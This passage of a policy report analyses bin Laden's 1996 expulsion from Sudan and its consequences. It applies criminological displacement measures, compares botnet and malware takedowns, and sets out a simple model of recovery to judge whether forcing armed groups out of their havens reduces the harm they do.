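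Pakistani intelligence officers reportedly introduced bin Laden to the Taliban's leaders in Kandahar. They also helped him regain control of camps near Khost, apparently hoping he would train militants to fight India in Kashmir. He promised the Taliban he would be discreet, then gave an inflammatory interview to CNN in March 1997. In response, Mullah Omar, the Taliban leader, "invited" him to move to Kandahar. Omar gave bin Laden's safety as the reason, but the 9/11 Commission thinks he more likely wanted a guest he could control.

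Bin Laden recovered financially through the "Golden Chain", a network of mostly Saudi and Gulf financiers that had paid for Arab volunteers in the Soviet war. The Commission describes his finances in Afghanistan as eventually strong but gives no amounts. The CIA had evidence that he was spending large sums to help the Taliban, so part of the new income probably went toward keeping them friendly. The seizure of his Sudanese companies mattered less than it must have seemed to in May 1996, because his most valuable asset was his reputation among donors, which Sudan could not confiscate.

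US intelligence estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 fighters trained in camps bin Laden supported from 1996 until September 2001, which is roughly 150 to 300 a month. Some of them trained for wars in which al-Qaeda had little part, and no more than a few hundred seem to have joined the organization. The estimate also does not show how many had trained by the time of the embassy bombings. But the camps gave al-Qaeda's leaders a very large pool of recruits from which to choose the best.

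By early 1998 there were clearer signs that al-Qaeda had recovered. On 23 February bin Laden, al-Zawahiri and three others published a *fatwa*, a religious ruling that none of them had the training to issue, telling Muslims that killing Americans anywhere was a duty. Bin Laden and al-Zawahiri had negotiated its wording while merging al-Qaeda with Egyptian Islamic Jihad. The Commission reads the *fatwa* as al-Qaeda's announcement that it had rebuilt and was stronger than before. That spring the Saudi government quietly broke up bin Laden's cells in the kingdom, which had been preparing to attack American forces with shoulder-fired missiles, and arrested scores of people.

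### The embassy bombings

The plan to attack the embassy in Nairobi dated from bin Laden's years in Khartoum. In December 1993 a team under Ali Mohamed, a former Egyptian officer and later a US Army instructor, began scouting targets in the city. In January 1994 bin Laden, Banshiri and other leaders studied the team's findings. They agreed that the American embassy was an easy target because a car bomb could park close to it, and they began to form a plan. Some members of the military committee and the Kenya cell had already trained with Hezbollah in Lebanon to learn the skills they needed.

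Four years later the attack had still not taken place, and the cell was in trouble. In August 1997 its members learned that American and Kenyan agents had searched Hage's house and tapped his telephone. They also read in a London newspaper that the former head of al-Qaeda's finance committee had surrendered to the Saudis. Hage returned to the United States and appeared before a grand jury. His successor, Fazul, faxed several sites to warn that the East African members were in grave danger.

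Al-Qaeda went ahead anyway, and less than a month after the February *fatwa* it began assembling teams in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam, Tanzania. Over the next four months they rented houses, bought trucks and bomb materials, and brought in at least one more explosives expert. On the morning of 7 August 1998 they bombed the US embassies in both cities within about five minutes of each other. The Nairobi bomb killed 213 people, 12 of them Americans, and injured about 5,000. The Dar es Salaam bomb killed 11.

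Until then al-Qaeda had mostly paid, trained and armed members of other groups to carry out attacks. This time bin Laden and his chief aides planned and directed the operation themselves.

### Sudan and Afghanistan as havens

| | Sudan, 1991–1996 | Afghanistan, 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint by the host | Slight at first, growing from 1995, ending in expulsion | Requests for discretion, but lasting protection from Mullah Omar |
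| Freedom of movement | Sudanese passports and easy passage through customs | Free movement inside the country, entry and exit without visas |
| Camps | Camps on farms, which Sudanese intelligence shielded from the police | A large network, with 10,000 to 20,000 trainees |
| Money | Companies with state privileges, later short of funds | Donations from Saudi and other financiers |
| US intelligence | No working embassy from February 1996, little help from Khartoum | Paid Afghan contacts, who reported on his movements |
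| US diplomatic reach | A government that wanted sanctions lifted | A movement that only three states recognized |

Sudan had imposed few limits on bin Laden at first. Bashir and Turabi appeared with him on television to celebrate roads and other projects he had helped pay for, and Sudanese intelligence officers helped al-Qaeda screen newcomers for foreign spies. But the government had to worry about its trade, neighbours and currency, and it gave way when the pressure grew. The Taliban had much less to lose. In the summer of 1998 they promised Prince Turki, the Saudi intelligence chief, that they would expel bin Laden, but Omar did not keep the promise and protected bin Laden even when other Taliban leaders objected.

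Al-Qaeda could move around and import weapons more easily in Afghanistan than in Sudan. Its members drove cars with Defence Ministry number plates and used the Afghan airline Ariana to bring in cash. Sudan had probably been the better base for travel abroad, since border officials in most countries would accept a Sudanese passport. But bin Laden did not need new passports immediately. The Washington Times (2006) reported that US analysts thought his many passports and private plane let him travel with little fear of interception.

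The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit had good reason to think the move was lucky for the agency. Its Afghan contacts, revived to hunt for a Pakistani who murdered two CIA employees in 1993, reported where bin Laden lived and how he guarded himself. According to the 9/11 Commission, the head of the Counterterrorist Center told the CIA's director, George Tenet, that his sources could follow bin Laden's activities and travels almost in real time.

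The CIA never turned this information into a capture. It rehearsed a night raid in which the tribesmen would seize bin Laden from Tarnak Farms, a walled compound of about 80 buildings near Kandahar airport. The lead officer in the field put the chance of capturing or killing him at about 40 per cent, while headquarters told the attorney general that the chance of success was about 30 per cent. The agency's leaders cancelled the raid on 29 May 1998, ten weeks before the embassy bombings, because they doubted it would work and feared that civilians would die. The unit chief had been right that bin Laden would be easier to watch in Afghanistan, but a capture also depended on the agency's leaders being willing to act on the intelligence.

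American diplomats were even less prepared. One told the Commission that the United States had "no policy" on Afghanistan. The State Department cared mainly about ending the civil war and about tension between India and Pakistan. It hoped that an American company's pipeline project might draw the Afghan factions into talks. In 1997 its officials asked to visit the militant camps, but the Taliban stalled and then refused.

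When Karl Inderfurth, the assistant secretary of state for South Asia, raised the issue of bin Laden with the Taliban's visiting envoys that December, one of them replied that if they expelled him, he would go to Iran and cause more trouble. This argument suited the Taliban, who did not want to act, but Sudan's experience of expelling him 19 months earlier made it somewhat credible.

Bill Richardson, the US ambassador to the UN, tried again in Kabul in April 1998. According to the Commission's final report, he asked the Taliban to expel bin Laden, but the Commission's staff had earlier written that he asked them to deliver bin Laden to the United States. The Taliban answered that bin Laden was no threat to Americans. After the embassy bombings, according to National Security Archive records, they claimed that there was too little evidence to convict him and even blamed Saddam Hussein. Other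 documents from the Archive (National Security Archive 2008) suggest that the American missile strikes of August 1998 brought the Taliban and al-Qaeda closer together. The UN sanctions imposed on the Taliban from 1999 also failed to make them surrender him.

State Department analysts foresaw some of this in the same summer of 1996, when they wrote that a long stay in Afghanistan "could prove more dangerous to US interests" than bin Laden's time in Khartoum had been. They cited the hundreds of Arab fighters who trained there and the extremist leaders who often gathered there. They wrote this after bin Laden had arrived, so it could not have influenced the decision to let him go. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, relaying a New York Times report, nevertheless presented it as a warning that the Clinton administration had ignored when it chose not to deter the move. The assessment could have been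 a reason to watch Afghanistan more closely, which the CIA unit did but the State Department largely did not.

### Whether keeping him in Sudan would have been safer

The Commission writes that al-Qaeda mounted no major operation of its own until 1998 "in large part because Bin Ladin lost his base in Sudan". This is the strongest argument for counting the expulsion as a success. Al-Qaeda's leaders spent much of 1996 and 1997 relocating, raising money and courting new hosts, which left them less time for bombings.

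Later in the same chapter, however, the Commission says only that disruptions to the Kenya cell may partly explain the delay in attacking the embassies, and that bin Laden's difficulties in Sudan, his move and Banshiri's death may also have played a role. The dates support this more cautious account. Bin Laden and his colleagues reviewed the Nairobi reports in January 1994, and he lived in Khartoum for another 28 months without attacking the embassy. The Commission dates his troubles in Sudan from 1995, so neither they nor the expulsion can explain why there was no attack in 1994. Losing the base perhaps accounts for about a year of the delay, though no one can separate its effect from that of the ferry accident or the police work in Nairobi.

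One expert witness in the Owens litigation argued that the expulsion may have hastened the attack. As long as bin Laden lived at a known address in Khartoum, an attack by his African cells would have exposed him to American retaliation. Once he was in Afghanistan, al-Qaeda could arm those cells more freely. The long inactivity before 1996 fits this theory, but nobody has produced evidence that bin Laden reasoned this way. He expected retaliation in Afghanistan too, and left Kandahar for the countryside before the bombs went off.

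Sudanese intelligence officers and Ijaz argued that Khartoum could have watched bin Laden better than anyone could in Afghanistan. That surveillance would have helped other countries only if Sudan had shared what it learned. Steven Simon, who worked on counterterrorism for the National Security Council, testified that Sudan had refused to provide usable intelligence on al-Qaeda's plans. Susan Rice told VOA that the Sudanese had neither handed over nor offered critical documents. Ted Dagne, an Africa specialist at the Congressional Research Service, agreed that they had supplied little of use. Dagne had less at stake than Rice and Simon, who had served in the administration that Ijaz was attacking.

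Bin Laden's record in Sudan also counts against leaving him there. His aides tried to buy uranium from a former Sudanese cabinet member for $1.5 million, and apparently paid before finding out it was fake. In about 1994, al-Qaeda's leaders decided to attack an American target in Saudi Arabia and shipped explosives to the Arabian Peninsula. A car bomb killed five Americans and two Indians in Riyadh in November 1995. There is no proof that bin Laden ordered that attack, but the men the Saudis executed for it said he had inspired them.

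A stronger argument for leaving bin Laden in Sudan is that he was already in decline there. By early 1996 he was losing money and followers, and his hosts had become unwilling to protect his allies. If he had stayed in Khartoum two more years under the same pressure, he might have become an exile with little influence. He would not have had the Taliban's protection or a network of camps to train thousands. But this assumes that Sudan would have kept restricting him after its critics stopped demanding his departure, and its government usually did as little as it could.

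The expulsion probably made al-Qaeda less dangerous for a year or two and more dangerous after that. Keeping bin Laden in Sudan probably would not have prevented the embassy bombings, because al-Qaeda had formed the cell and chosen the target before the move. It might more plausibly have limited what followed, when al-Qaeda had years to select and prepare recruits under a government that would not give him up.

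Taking bin Laden into custody would have changed more than either course. A US counterterrorism official said in October 2001 that capturing him in 1996 would probably have prevented the September 11 attacks, the Los Angeles Times reported. Extremist networks and terrorist attacks would still have existed, the official said, but with fewer resources and without one person to rally support. The official was speaking in hindsight, but the judgment is persuasive because al-Qaeda's recovery relied so heavily on bin Laden's own standing with donors and with Mullah Omar. The Nairobi cell might have attacked without him, but it would have had to find another source of money and direction.

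### Owens v. Republic of Sudan

Victims of the embassy bombings and their families began suing Sudan in October 2001. Foreign states are normally immune from such suits, but US law makes an exception for designated state sponsors of terrorism that give material support to an attack. The plaintiffs had to show "proximate cause", meaning that Sudan's help was a substantial factor in the events leading to the bombings and that the harm was a reasonably foreseeable result of that help.

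Sudan argued that it broke the chain of causation when it expelled bin Laden in 1996, two years before the embassy bombings. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument on 28 July 2017.

The court did not believe that Sudan had cut its ties with al-Qaeda. US government reports placed al-Qaeda members in the country in late 1998 and again in 2000. Sudan replied that these reports did not cover the period between the expulsion and the bombings. The judges thought it very unlikely that Sudan had broken completely with al-Qaeda in 1996 and then welcomed it back just after it had bombed two embassies. The inference is sensible, but it does not show how many members had stayed or whether they had any part in the Kenya bombing.

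The court also held that a complete break with al-Qaeda would have made no difference. Sudan quoted the 9/11 Commission's finding that bin Laden left "significantly weakened", but the judges answered that the expulsion "did not undo the support Sudan provided in the previous years". Under Sudan's protection, al-Qaeda had gained members, learned from more experienced groups and set up the cells that carried out the bombings. Sudanese officials had even let Kherchtou smuggle $10,000 to the Kenya cell. The judges called the expulsion at most a temporary setback for al-Qaeda and found that, on balance, the group had gained greatly from its years in Sudan.

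The ruling is weaker historical evidence than it appears, because Sudan had stopped defending itself by the time the trial court heard the evidence in 2010, and nobody cross-examined the plaintiffs' three experts. The appeals court asked only whether the plaintiffs had met what it called a "rather modest" burden. Earlier in the case, Sudan had submitted statements from Timothy Carney, the former US ambassador, and a former FBI agent that Sudan had neither helped al-Qaeda nor known its aims. The US government blocked the plaintiffs' attempt to question the two men, and the appeals court refused to let Sudan rely on their statements.

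The judges also quoted an expert who claimed that most of the planning took place between 1991 and 1997, and they wrote that bin Laden was mostly in Sudan during those years. But he spent the last year and a half of that period in Afghanistan, and the Commission found that the teams did much of the practical work in 1998.

The court accepted that no evidence showed that Sudan had known of the embassy plot or intended its help to cause the bombings, but held that the law required neither. According to SCOTUSblog's *Sudan v. Owens*, Sudan then asked the US Supreme Court to consider whether a state's intent should matter.

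Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, surrendering bin Laden probably would not have freed Sudan from liability either, because the Nairobi cell had already benefited from Sudan's help. A host that expects to pay damages for past support whatever it does has one less reason to choose surrender over expulsion.

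## How to measure displacement

People who disagree about whether pressure on a host worked are often applying different tests to the same facts. The D.C. Circuit thought that bin Laden's expulsion from Sudan had achieved little, but the United States had asked only that he leave, and by that standard the expulsion succeeded.

A flight record can settle some of these tests. Others depend on displacement, which occurs when pressure ends a harmful activity in one place but the activity continues in another. Criminologists have studied displacement since the 1970s, mostly to learn whether policing reduces crime or just moves it nearby. Their methods are also useful for studying harbored actors, but need some changes to fit a group that may attack only once in several years.

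### Five tests of success

| Test | What it asks | Bin Laden's expulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Legal demand | Did the host do what the demand required? | Yes for the American request that he leave; no for the extradition of the three suspects |
| Harboring | Has the host stopped protecting or tolerating the actor? | Yes for bin Laden himself; some of his people stayed |
| Custody | Does a state or court hold the actor? | No |
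| Total harm | Does the actor do less harm, counting every place where it operates? | Probably less for a year or two, then more |
| Time and access | Did pressure delay the actor, or make it easier to watch or seize? | Some delay and better surveillance, but no capture |

Diplomats can usually apply the legal and harboring tests within weeks. Total harm may take years to show, and by then other causes have affected it and the officials responsible have left their posts. Governments are therefore tempted to announce success based on the early tests and never measure total harm.

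The tests can also conflict. Ending a host's protection may take away outsiders' best chance to watch the actor, as Sudanese intelligence officers later complained. Detaining a leader can leave a trained cell free to continue operating. If a demand for departure does not specify a destination, the host can comply fully and still make things worse.

Total harm should carry the most weight, because what the other tests measure matters largely as a way to reduce it. Gaining time, for example, helps only if somebody uses it. Custody is a partial exception, since a trial has value for victims whatever happens to the rest of the organization.

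### The weighted displacement quotient

A burglar who finds more police on his usual street can work at another hour, move to another street, choose other targets, change his method or take up a different crime. Ratcliffe and Breen, in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement* (2011), count all of these as displacement, though most studies look only for movement from place to place. Crime can also decrease on streets where the police have done nothing new, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Offenders may overestimate how far the patrols extend, or decide that crime in the area has become too much trouble.

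Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, proposed a standard way to tell the two effects apart. Their weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) compares the change near an operation with the change inside it:

WDQ = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

The terms are:

- A, the number of crimes in the target area, where the police act;
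- B, the number in a buffer area, where displaced crime would most likely go;
- C, the number in a control area, which shows the general trend in the region;
- 0, the period before the operation, and 1, the period during or after it.

The numerator is the change in the buffer area and the denominator is the change in the target area, both relative to the control area. Dividing by C keeps a general rise or fall in crime from looking like an effect of the operation.

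Suppose crimes in the control area fall from 1,000 to 900. In the target area they fall from 600 to 360, so the ratio to the control area drops from 0.60 to 0.40, a change of −0.20. In the buffer area they rise from 300 to 315, so the ratio rises from 0.30 to 0.35, a change of +0.05. The quotient is 0.05 / −0.20, or −0.25, which means that displacement to the buffer area offset a quarter of the gain in the target area.

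Crime was falling by a tenth in the region, so without the operation one would have expected 270 crimes in the buffer area. It recorded 315, which was 45 more than expected, while the target area recorded 180 fewer than expected. Raw counts would have missed most of this displacement, because the buffer area recorded only 15 more crimes than before.

A quotient of zero means the operation had no effect on the buffer area. Between zero and −1, displacement cancels part of the gain, and at −1 it cancels all of it. Below −1, displacement exceeds the gain, so the operation did more harm than good. A positive quotient means crime fell in the buffer area too. Bowers and Johnson add that displacement can be attributed to an operation only if crime fell in the target area. Otherwise there was no gain to displace, and a rise nearby must have some other cause.

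The quotient does not show how large the gain was, since four crimes prevented and one displaced give the same −0.25 as 4,000 and 1,000. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* therefore adds a total net effect, in numbers of crimes. With the letters used above, it is

TNE = [A0 × (C1/C0) − A1] + [B0 × (C1/C0) − B1].

In the example this gives 180 − 45, or 135 crimes prevented overall.

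The result depends heavily on where the analyst draws the buffer around the target area. Ratcliffe and Breen warn against a uniform ring, because a river, a busy road or the edge of a gang's territory may stop offenders from moving that way. A buffer that is too large includes crime unrelated to the police operation. They tried the method on a 2005 operation in Camden, New Jersey, and found that crime fell markedly in the target area and also fell in the buffer.

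For a harbored actor, the right buffer may be on another continent. A ring drawn around Sudan would not have included Jalalabad, where bin Laden went. Ratcliffe and Breen cite the criminologist John Eck's finding that displacement is least likely towards unfamiliar places, targets and behaviour. This suggests a better method, which is to list the places the actor already knows and has used. For bin Laden, Afghanistan would have been near the top of that list.

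The quotient also works only if offenders do harm in the place where police put pressure on them. Al-Qaeda planned and trained in Sudan but attacked, or helped others attack, elsewhere. A count of its attacks inside Sudan would have been close to zero both before and after the expulsion, so the formula's denominator would have had almost no change to measure. For havens, A and B have to measure something the actor does or keeps in each place, such as training, and the harm it does worldwide has to be counted separately.

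### What studies of policing have found

The best-known review of displacement, by Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers in 2009, began with more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder or riskier to commit, for example with better locks or lighting. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, 102 of the evaluations contained some check for displacement or diffusion, and these yielded 574 observations. Two reviewers independently recorded whether each observation was consistent with either effect. They found signs of displacement in 26 per cent of the observations and of diffusion in 27 per cent. Where displacement occurred, it tended to be smaller than the gain from the intervention.

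These are percentages of observations, many of which come from the same project, so they do not mean that 26 per cent of crime moved. "Consistent with" is also a loose standard. Still, the review is strong evidence against the common belief that crime prevention always pushes crime elsewhere.

Later research on hot-spot policing, which concentrates officers on the few streets or addresses with the most crime, found similar results. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests, of which 62 reported noteworthy reductions in crime. Of the 40 tests that allowed them to estimate effects on nearby areas, 29 leaned towards diffusion, meaning that nearby areas also benefited, and 11 towards displacement. Only one study, of foot patrols in Philadelphia, found statistically significant displacement.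 The average effect nearby was a small improvement of 0.086 standard deviations. Turchan and Braga (2024), in *The effects of hot spots policing on violence*, found no evidence in 38 tests that violent crime moved, but they used the earlier review's data, so this is not independent confirmation.

The strongest challenge comes from Bogotá, where the city government let researchers randomize police patrols and municipal services. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) describes 1,919 street segments with security problems. For eight months, police patrolled 756 of them for about 77 minutes a day more than the usual 92. Contractors improved lighting and cleared rubbish on 201 segments, some of which also had the extra patrols. The researchers looked for changes on nearly 78,000 other segments within 250 metres.

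They estimated that the two measures prevented about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets, while the total for the city rose by about 800, or 2 per cent. Neither figure differs reliably from zero. Taken literally, the figures imply about 900 extra crimes nearby for 100 prevented, but they are too rough to support a ratio, and it is hard to see how patrols could have moved nine times as many crimes as they stopped. In the published version of the study, however, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) rule out a total reduction of more than 2 per cent.

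The effect differed by type of crime. Property crimes rose by an estimated 990 and violent crimes fell by 177. The difference between the two was statistically significant, though the fall in violent crime alone was not. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief has a lasting motive and will look for another street, while a man who does not attack someone in a moment of rage may never do so. They cite research finding that drug trafficking in Mexico moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased.

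They also have a reasonable complaint about the earlier studies. The median hot-spot study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and some looked for displacement only one or two blocks away. Braga and colleagues concede that displacement is very hard to detect, and quote an older argument that displaced crime may fall outside the area studied or disappear into normal variation. Averaging many small studies reduces chance errors, but it does not correct the result if all of them looked in too small an area.

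The average result from policing is probably weak evidence about a group like al-Qaeda. Hot-spot policing works best on offenders who act on impulse or depend on one convenient place. Bin Laden had a long-term plan, money to travel, and friends abroad, so he resembled the Mexican traffickers much more than a burglar. But the research is right that place matters, since he could not take his land and tax privileges in Sudan with him.

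### Why a count of attacks misleads

A police department that records thousands of crimes a year can detect a change of a few per cent. But a terrorist group may carry out only one major attack in four years, or none, so analysts have to judge the effect of an expulsion long before there are enough attacks to measure it.

Suppose a group carries out one large attack every four years on average, at random times. The chance that two years pass without one is e^(−0.5), or about 61 per cent. If moving to a better haven doubles the rate to one every two years, the chance of two quiet years is still e^(−1), or about 37 per cent. Two quiet years after an expulsion are therefore weak evidence that it worked, and it would take decades of records to tell the two rates apart with any confidence. The 26 months between bin Laden's departure from Sudan and the embassy bombings were a quiet period of this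 kind.

Attacks also vary greatly in size. If a group carries out ten attacks that kill ten people each in its old haven, and one that kills 1,000 in its new haven, incidents fall by 90 per cent while deaths rise tenfold. An analyst who calculated the WDQ from incident counts would report a great success.

Policing has a milder version of this problem. In a trial in the West Midlands of England, which Braga and colleagues include in their review, reports of street crime and antisocial behaviour fell by 14 per cent in the patrolled hot spots relative to the others. But the Crime Harm Index, which weights offences by seriousness, increased there. The reverse may have happened in Bogotá, with more thefts but fewer killings and rapes, although the estimates for serious violence are imprecise.

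Weighting attacks by severity helps when there are enough of them. When attacks are very rare, weighting makes the numbers even less stable, because a single attack dominates the total. The alternative is to measure capability, meaning what the actor could do if it chose, given its money, skilled members, training sites, safe communications and freedom to travel. In principle, an intelligence service can estimate the surviving fraction, the share of this capability that remains after a forced move, within months.

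Measuring capability has its own weaknesses. Its parts can't simply be averaged, because a group with plenty of money but no bomb-maker is less dangerous than the average would suggest. Analysts also see some losses more easily than others. Sudan's seizure of bin Laden's companies left public traces, but no register recorded his standing with Gulf donors. Capability is still the better early measure, as long as analysts treat it as an estimate rather than a count.

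### McColo, Lumma and Aeza

Criminal computer networks offer much better data on displacement. Their operators depend on hosting companies much as an armed group depends on a host state, and they cause harm constantly.

On 11 November 2008, two internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian company that rented out servers. Complaints about its customers had achieved nothing until a Washington Post investigation reached the providers. According to *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009), those customers included the controllers of six major botnets, networks of infected computers that send spam on command. The infected computers, scattered around the world, stayed infected but lost contact with the servers that controlled them.

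Spam fell at once, but estimates of the fall varied widely. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam sources for mail providers to block, saw a drop of about 60 per cent, while other reports ranged from 5 to 90 per cent. Spamhaus suggested that the low figures came from places that counted spam only after their filters had removed much of it. Clayton found similar variation within one British provider with about 150,000 customers. One of its filters, which rejected mail to nonexistent addresses, had stopped as many as 900,000 messages on some days before the fall, but only about 50,000 afterwards. Anyone relying on that filter alone would have thought that spam had nearly ended.

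Spam began to recover within two weeks of the McColo shutdown. It took four months to return to its old level, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). eWeek, a technology magazine, reported that Google dated the full recovery to the second half of March 2009, while the security firm MessageLabs dated it to February. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found some reduction in 87 per cent of the regions that sent spam, but the reduction did not last.

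The spam operators kept most of what they needed. When McColo regained a connection through another provider for a few hours, Spamhaus saw the infected machines start sending spam again. So the 60 per cent fall in spam did not mean that the operators had lost 60 per cent of their capability. A state that expels a group can similarly mistake a pause in attacks for a loss of members.

The action against Lumma Stealer in May 2025 was larger and achieved less by this measure. Lumma is malware that steals information from infected computers, and its operators sell access to it to other criminals. SecurityWeek's *Lumma Stealer Malware Returns After Takedown Attempt* reports that Microsoft and law enforcement agencies in several countries took down or blocked 2,300 domains and took over the control panel of Lumma's marketplace. The security company Trend Micro saw the number of its customers' accounts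 targeted by Lumma dip only slightly that month and return to its usual level over June and July.

SC Media's *Lumma infostealer recovers from global clampdown* attributes Lumma's quick return to the failure to seize its central server. The operators also began using other hosting companies, including Russia-based Selectel. The figure of 2,300 domains measures how much work the authorities did, but it is a poor guide to how much the operators lost, because they could replace domains cheaply.

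Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025) said the action should slow the attackers, make their campaigns less effective and cut their profits, but did not promise to end the malware permanently. Two months of partial disruption modestly meets this time-and-access test. The action would fail a test of lasting harm, at least on Trend Micro's figures, which cover only its own customers.

Later in 2025 someone exposed the alleged core members of Lumma online. Lumma's activity then fell markedly, according to Trend Micro, and many customers moved to two rival products, Vidar and StealC. Its activity began to rise again in the week of 20 October. An analyst who counted only Lumma infections would have missed the thefts its former customers kept committing with other tools. This is displacement of method, which can occur without anyone changing country. The equivalent among armed groups would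 be a group that breaks up under pressure while its members join another.

| Action | What it removed | Measured fall | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, November 2008 | Connection to the controllers of six botnets | About 60 per cent of spam, by Spamhaus's count | Old level after three to four months |
| Lumma, May 2025 | 2,300 domains and the control panel | Slight dip in targeted accounts | Usual level within about two months |
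| DanaBot, May 2025 | Its working infrastructure | No comparable figure | New activity after about six months |

ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025) reports the return of DanaBot, another malware service. Its operators had rebuilt their control servers behind Tor, a network that hides a server's location. The six months measure the time until researchers saw new activity, not a full recovery, so they are not directly comparable with the other two cases.

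A formal measure such as sanctions may do little to disrupt its target. In July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian hosting company, for renting servers to cybercriminals, including Lumma's operators. In November it also sanctioned Hypercore, a company registered in Britain, which it described as a front to which Aeza had moved its infrastructure. There seems to be no public figure for how much crime the sanctions interrupted. Moving to a new company probably harms a host much less than losing its machines, customers or staff, and it meant the Treasury had to issue new sanctions.

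### A model of recovery

This report uses a simple model of its own, not one from the criminological literature, to illustrate how a setback, a delay and an eventual gain for the actor are related. The model treats capability as a single number that grows at a constant percentage rate.

Let f be the surviving fraction and D the time in which the actor's capability doubles. If growth continues at the old rate after the move, the actor reaches every later level of capability behind schedule by

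delay = D × log2(1/f).

The logarithm is the number of doublings the actor has to repeat. An actor that keeps a quarter of its capability has to repeat two. If its capability doubles every 12 months, the move sets it back 24 months, and it stays that far behind where it would have been.

Harsher pressure adds less delay than one might expect. Cutting the surviving fraction from a quarter to an eighth adds only one doubling time, which is a year for an actor that doubles every year and a month for one that doubles every month, as software that copies itself might.

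The new haven may also let the actor grow faster. Let g1 be the growth rate in the old haven and g2 the rate in the new one, where each rate is ln 2 divided by the doubling time. The actor catches up with the path it would have followed without the move when f × e^(g2 × t) = e^(g1 × t), which gives

t = ln(1/f) / (g2 − g1).

If an actor keeps a quarter of its capability after the move (f = 0.25), and its doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, it takes 24 months to reach the capability it would have had if it had stayed. The table sets capability just before the move at 1.

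| Months after the move | No move | Move, same growth | Move, faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 24 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 36 | 8 | 2 | 16 |

The benefit of moving the fast-growing actor is greatest at 12 months, when the actor is back at its starting strength but would have been twice as strong without the move. An observer who compares it only with its starting strength might think the benefit has ended. The benefit is actually gone at 24 months, and at 36 months the actor is twice as strong as it would have been without the move.

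If the harm done each month is proportional to capability, one can also add up the harm over time. After about month 34, the expulsion has done more harm than good, because the extra harm since month 24 exceeds the harm avoided before then. A government could therefore correctly calculate a clear net benefit after two years and a net loss after four.

If the actor grows more slowly in the new haven, it never catches up to where it would have been had it stayed, and the benefit of expulsion increases every month. The destination can therefore matter more than the damage done by the move, and a government that presses for expulsion without regard to where the actor goes leaves g2, the growth rate in the new haven, to chance.

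Repeated expulsions can keep an actor weak even if each one is only a temporary setback. Capability shrinks over time if the moves are less than D × log2(1/f) apart, where D is now the doubling time in the new haven. In the example, that means an expulsion at least once a year. This optimistically assumes that every host gives way and that the actor learns nothing. Google thought that the spammers had changed their methods to avoid another shutdown like McColo's, and DanaBot's operators hid their new servers, so the surviving fraction, f, may well rise with each attempt.

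The model is hard to fit to real cases because we can't tell how much an actor lost from its recovery time alone. If McColo's customers kept 40 per cent of their capability and took four months to return to their old level, they were doubling about every three months. But their infected machines had survived, so they may have lost far less and grown back more slowly. Al-Qaeda presents the same problem. It seems to have regained its strength by February 1998, 21 months after leaving Sudan, but it could have lost half its capability and doubled every 21 months, or lost three-quarters and doubled every ten and a half.

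Real growth also has limits, such as the number of willing donors or what a host will tolerate. A group may need a minimum level of people and money to attack at all, and a move that pushes it below that level could bring a much larger benefit than the formula predicts. The equations mainly help a government identify what it needs to know before it presses a host to expel someone: how much the actor would keep, where it would go, and how fast it could grow there.

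## Other armed groups driven from their hosts

Al-Qaeda grew stronger in Afghanistan than it had been in Sudan, but one case cannot show whether forced moves usually strengthen a group. Three Palestinian organizations lost their hosts between 1970 and 1999, with different results. The Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) recovered from its first expulsion but never regained its armed strength after the second. Abu Nidal's organization carried out its worst attacks after one host expelled it, but declined after the next host expelled it too. Hamas's leaders lost their offices in Jordan a year before a Palestinian uprising in which the group killed more Israelis than it ever had before.

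### The PLO's moves to Lebanon and Tunis

The Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) is an umbrella body of Palestinian nationalist groups, and Yasser Arafat's Fatah has dominated it since 1969. After Israel captured the West Bank in 1967, PLO fighters raided it from Jordan, where they ran camps and checkpoints outside King Hussein's control. The pressure on them came mainly from Hussein, whose country suffered the Israeli reprisals. He demanded that they obey Jordanian law and keep their weapons out of the cities. In September 1970 one PLO faction hijacked several airliners and blew up three of them at a desert airstrip in Jordan. The Jordanian army attacked the PLO on 17 September, and by July 1971 it had driven the last fighters from the hills around Jerash and Ajloun.

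Most of the PLO's survivors went to Lebanon. In 1969 the commander of the Lebanese army had signed an agreement that let armed Palestinians control the refugee camps and operate against Israel from southern Lebanon. Like bin Laden in 1996, the PLO moved to a place where it already had people and permission to stay.

Raids across the Jordan River almost stopped, but attacks elsewhere increased. Palestinian militants named a new group, Black September, after the month of the Jordanian offensive. It killed Jordan's prime minister in Cairo in 1971, eleven members of Israel's Olympic team in Munich in 1972, and three Western diplomats in Khartoum in 1973. *Economic Sanctions and the Dynamics of Terrorist Campaigns* (McLean, Hinkkainen and colleagues, 2018) classifies Black September as a clandestine wing of Fatah and counts attacks by it in ten countries, the most for any group in the data. Fatah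 wound the campaign down by about 1974, when the PLO was gaining diplomatic recognition. By then Fatah and its allies were attacking Israel from Lebanon, so the expulsion had solved Jordan's problem but left Israel facing much of the same force on its northern border.

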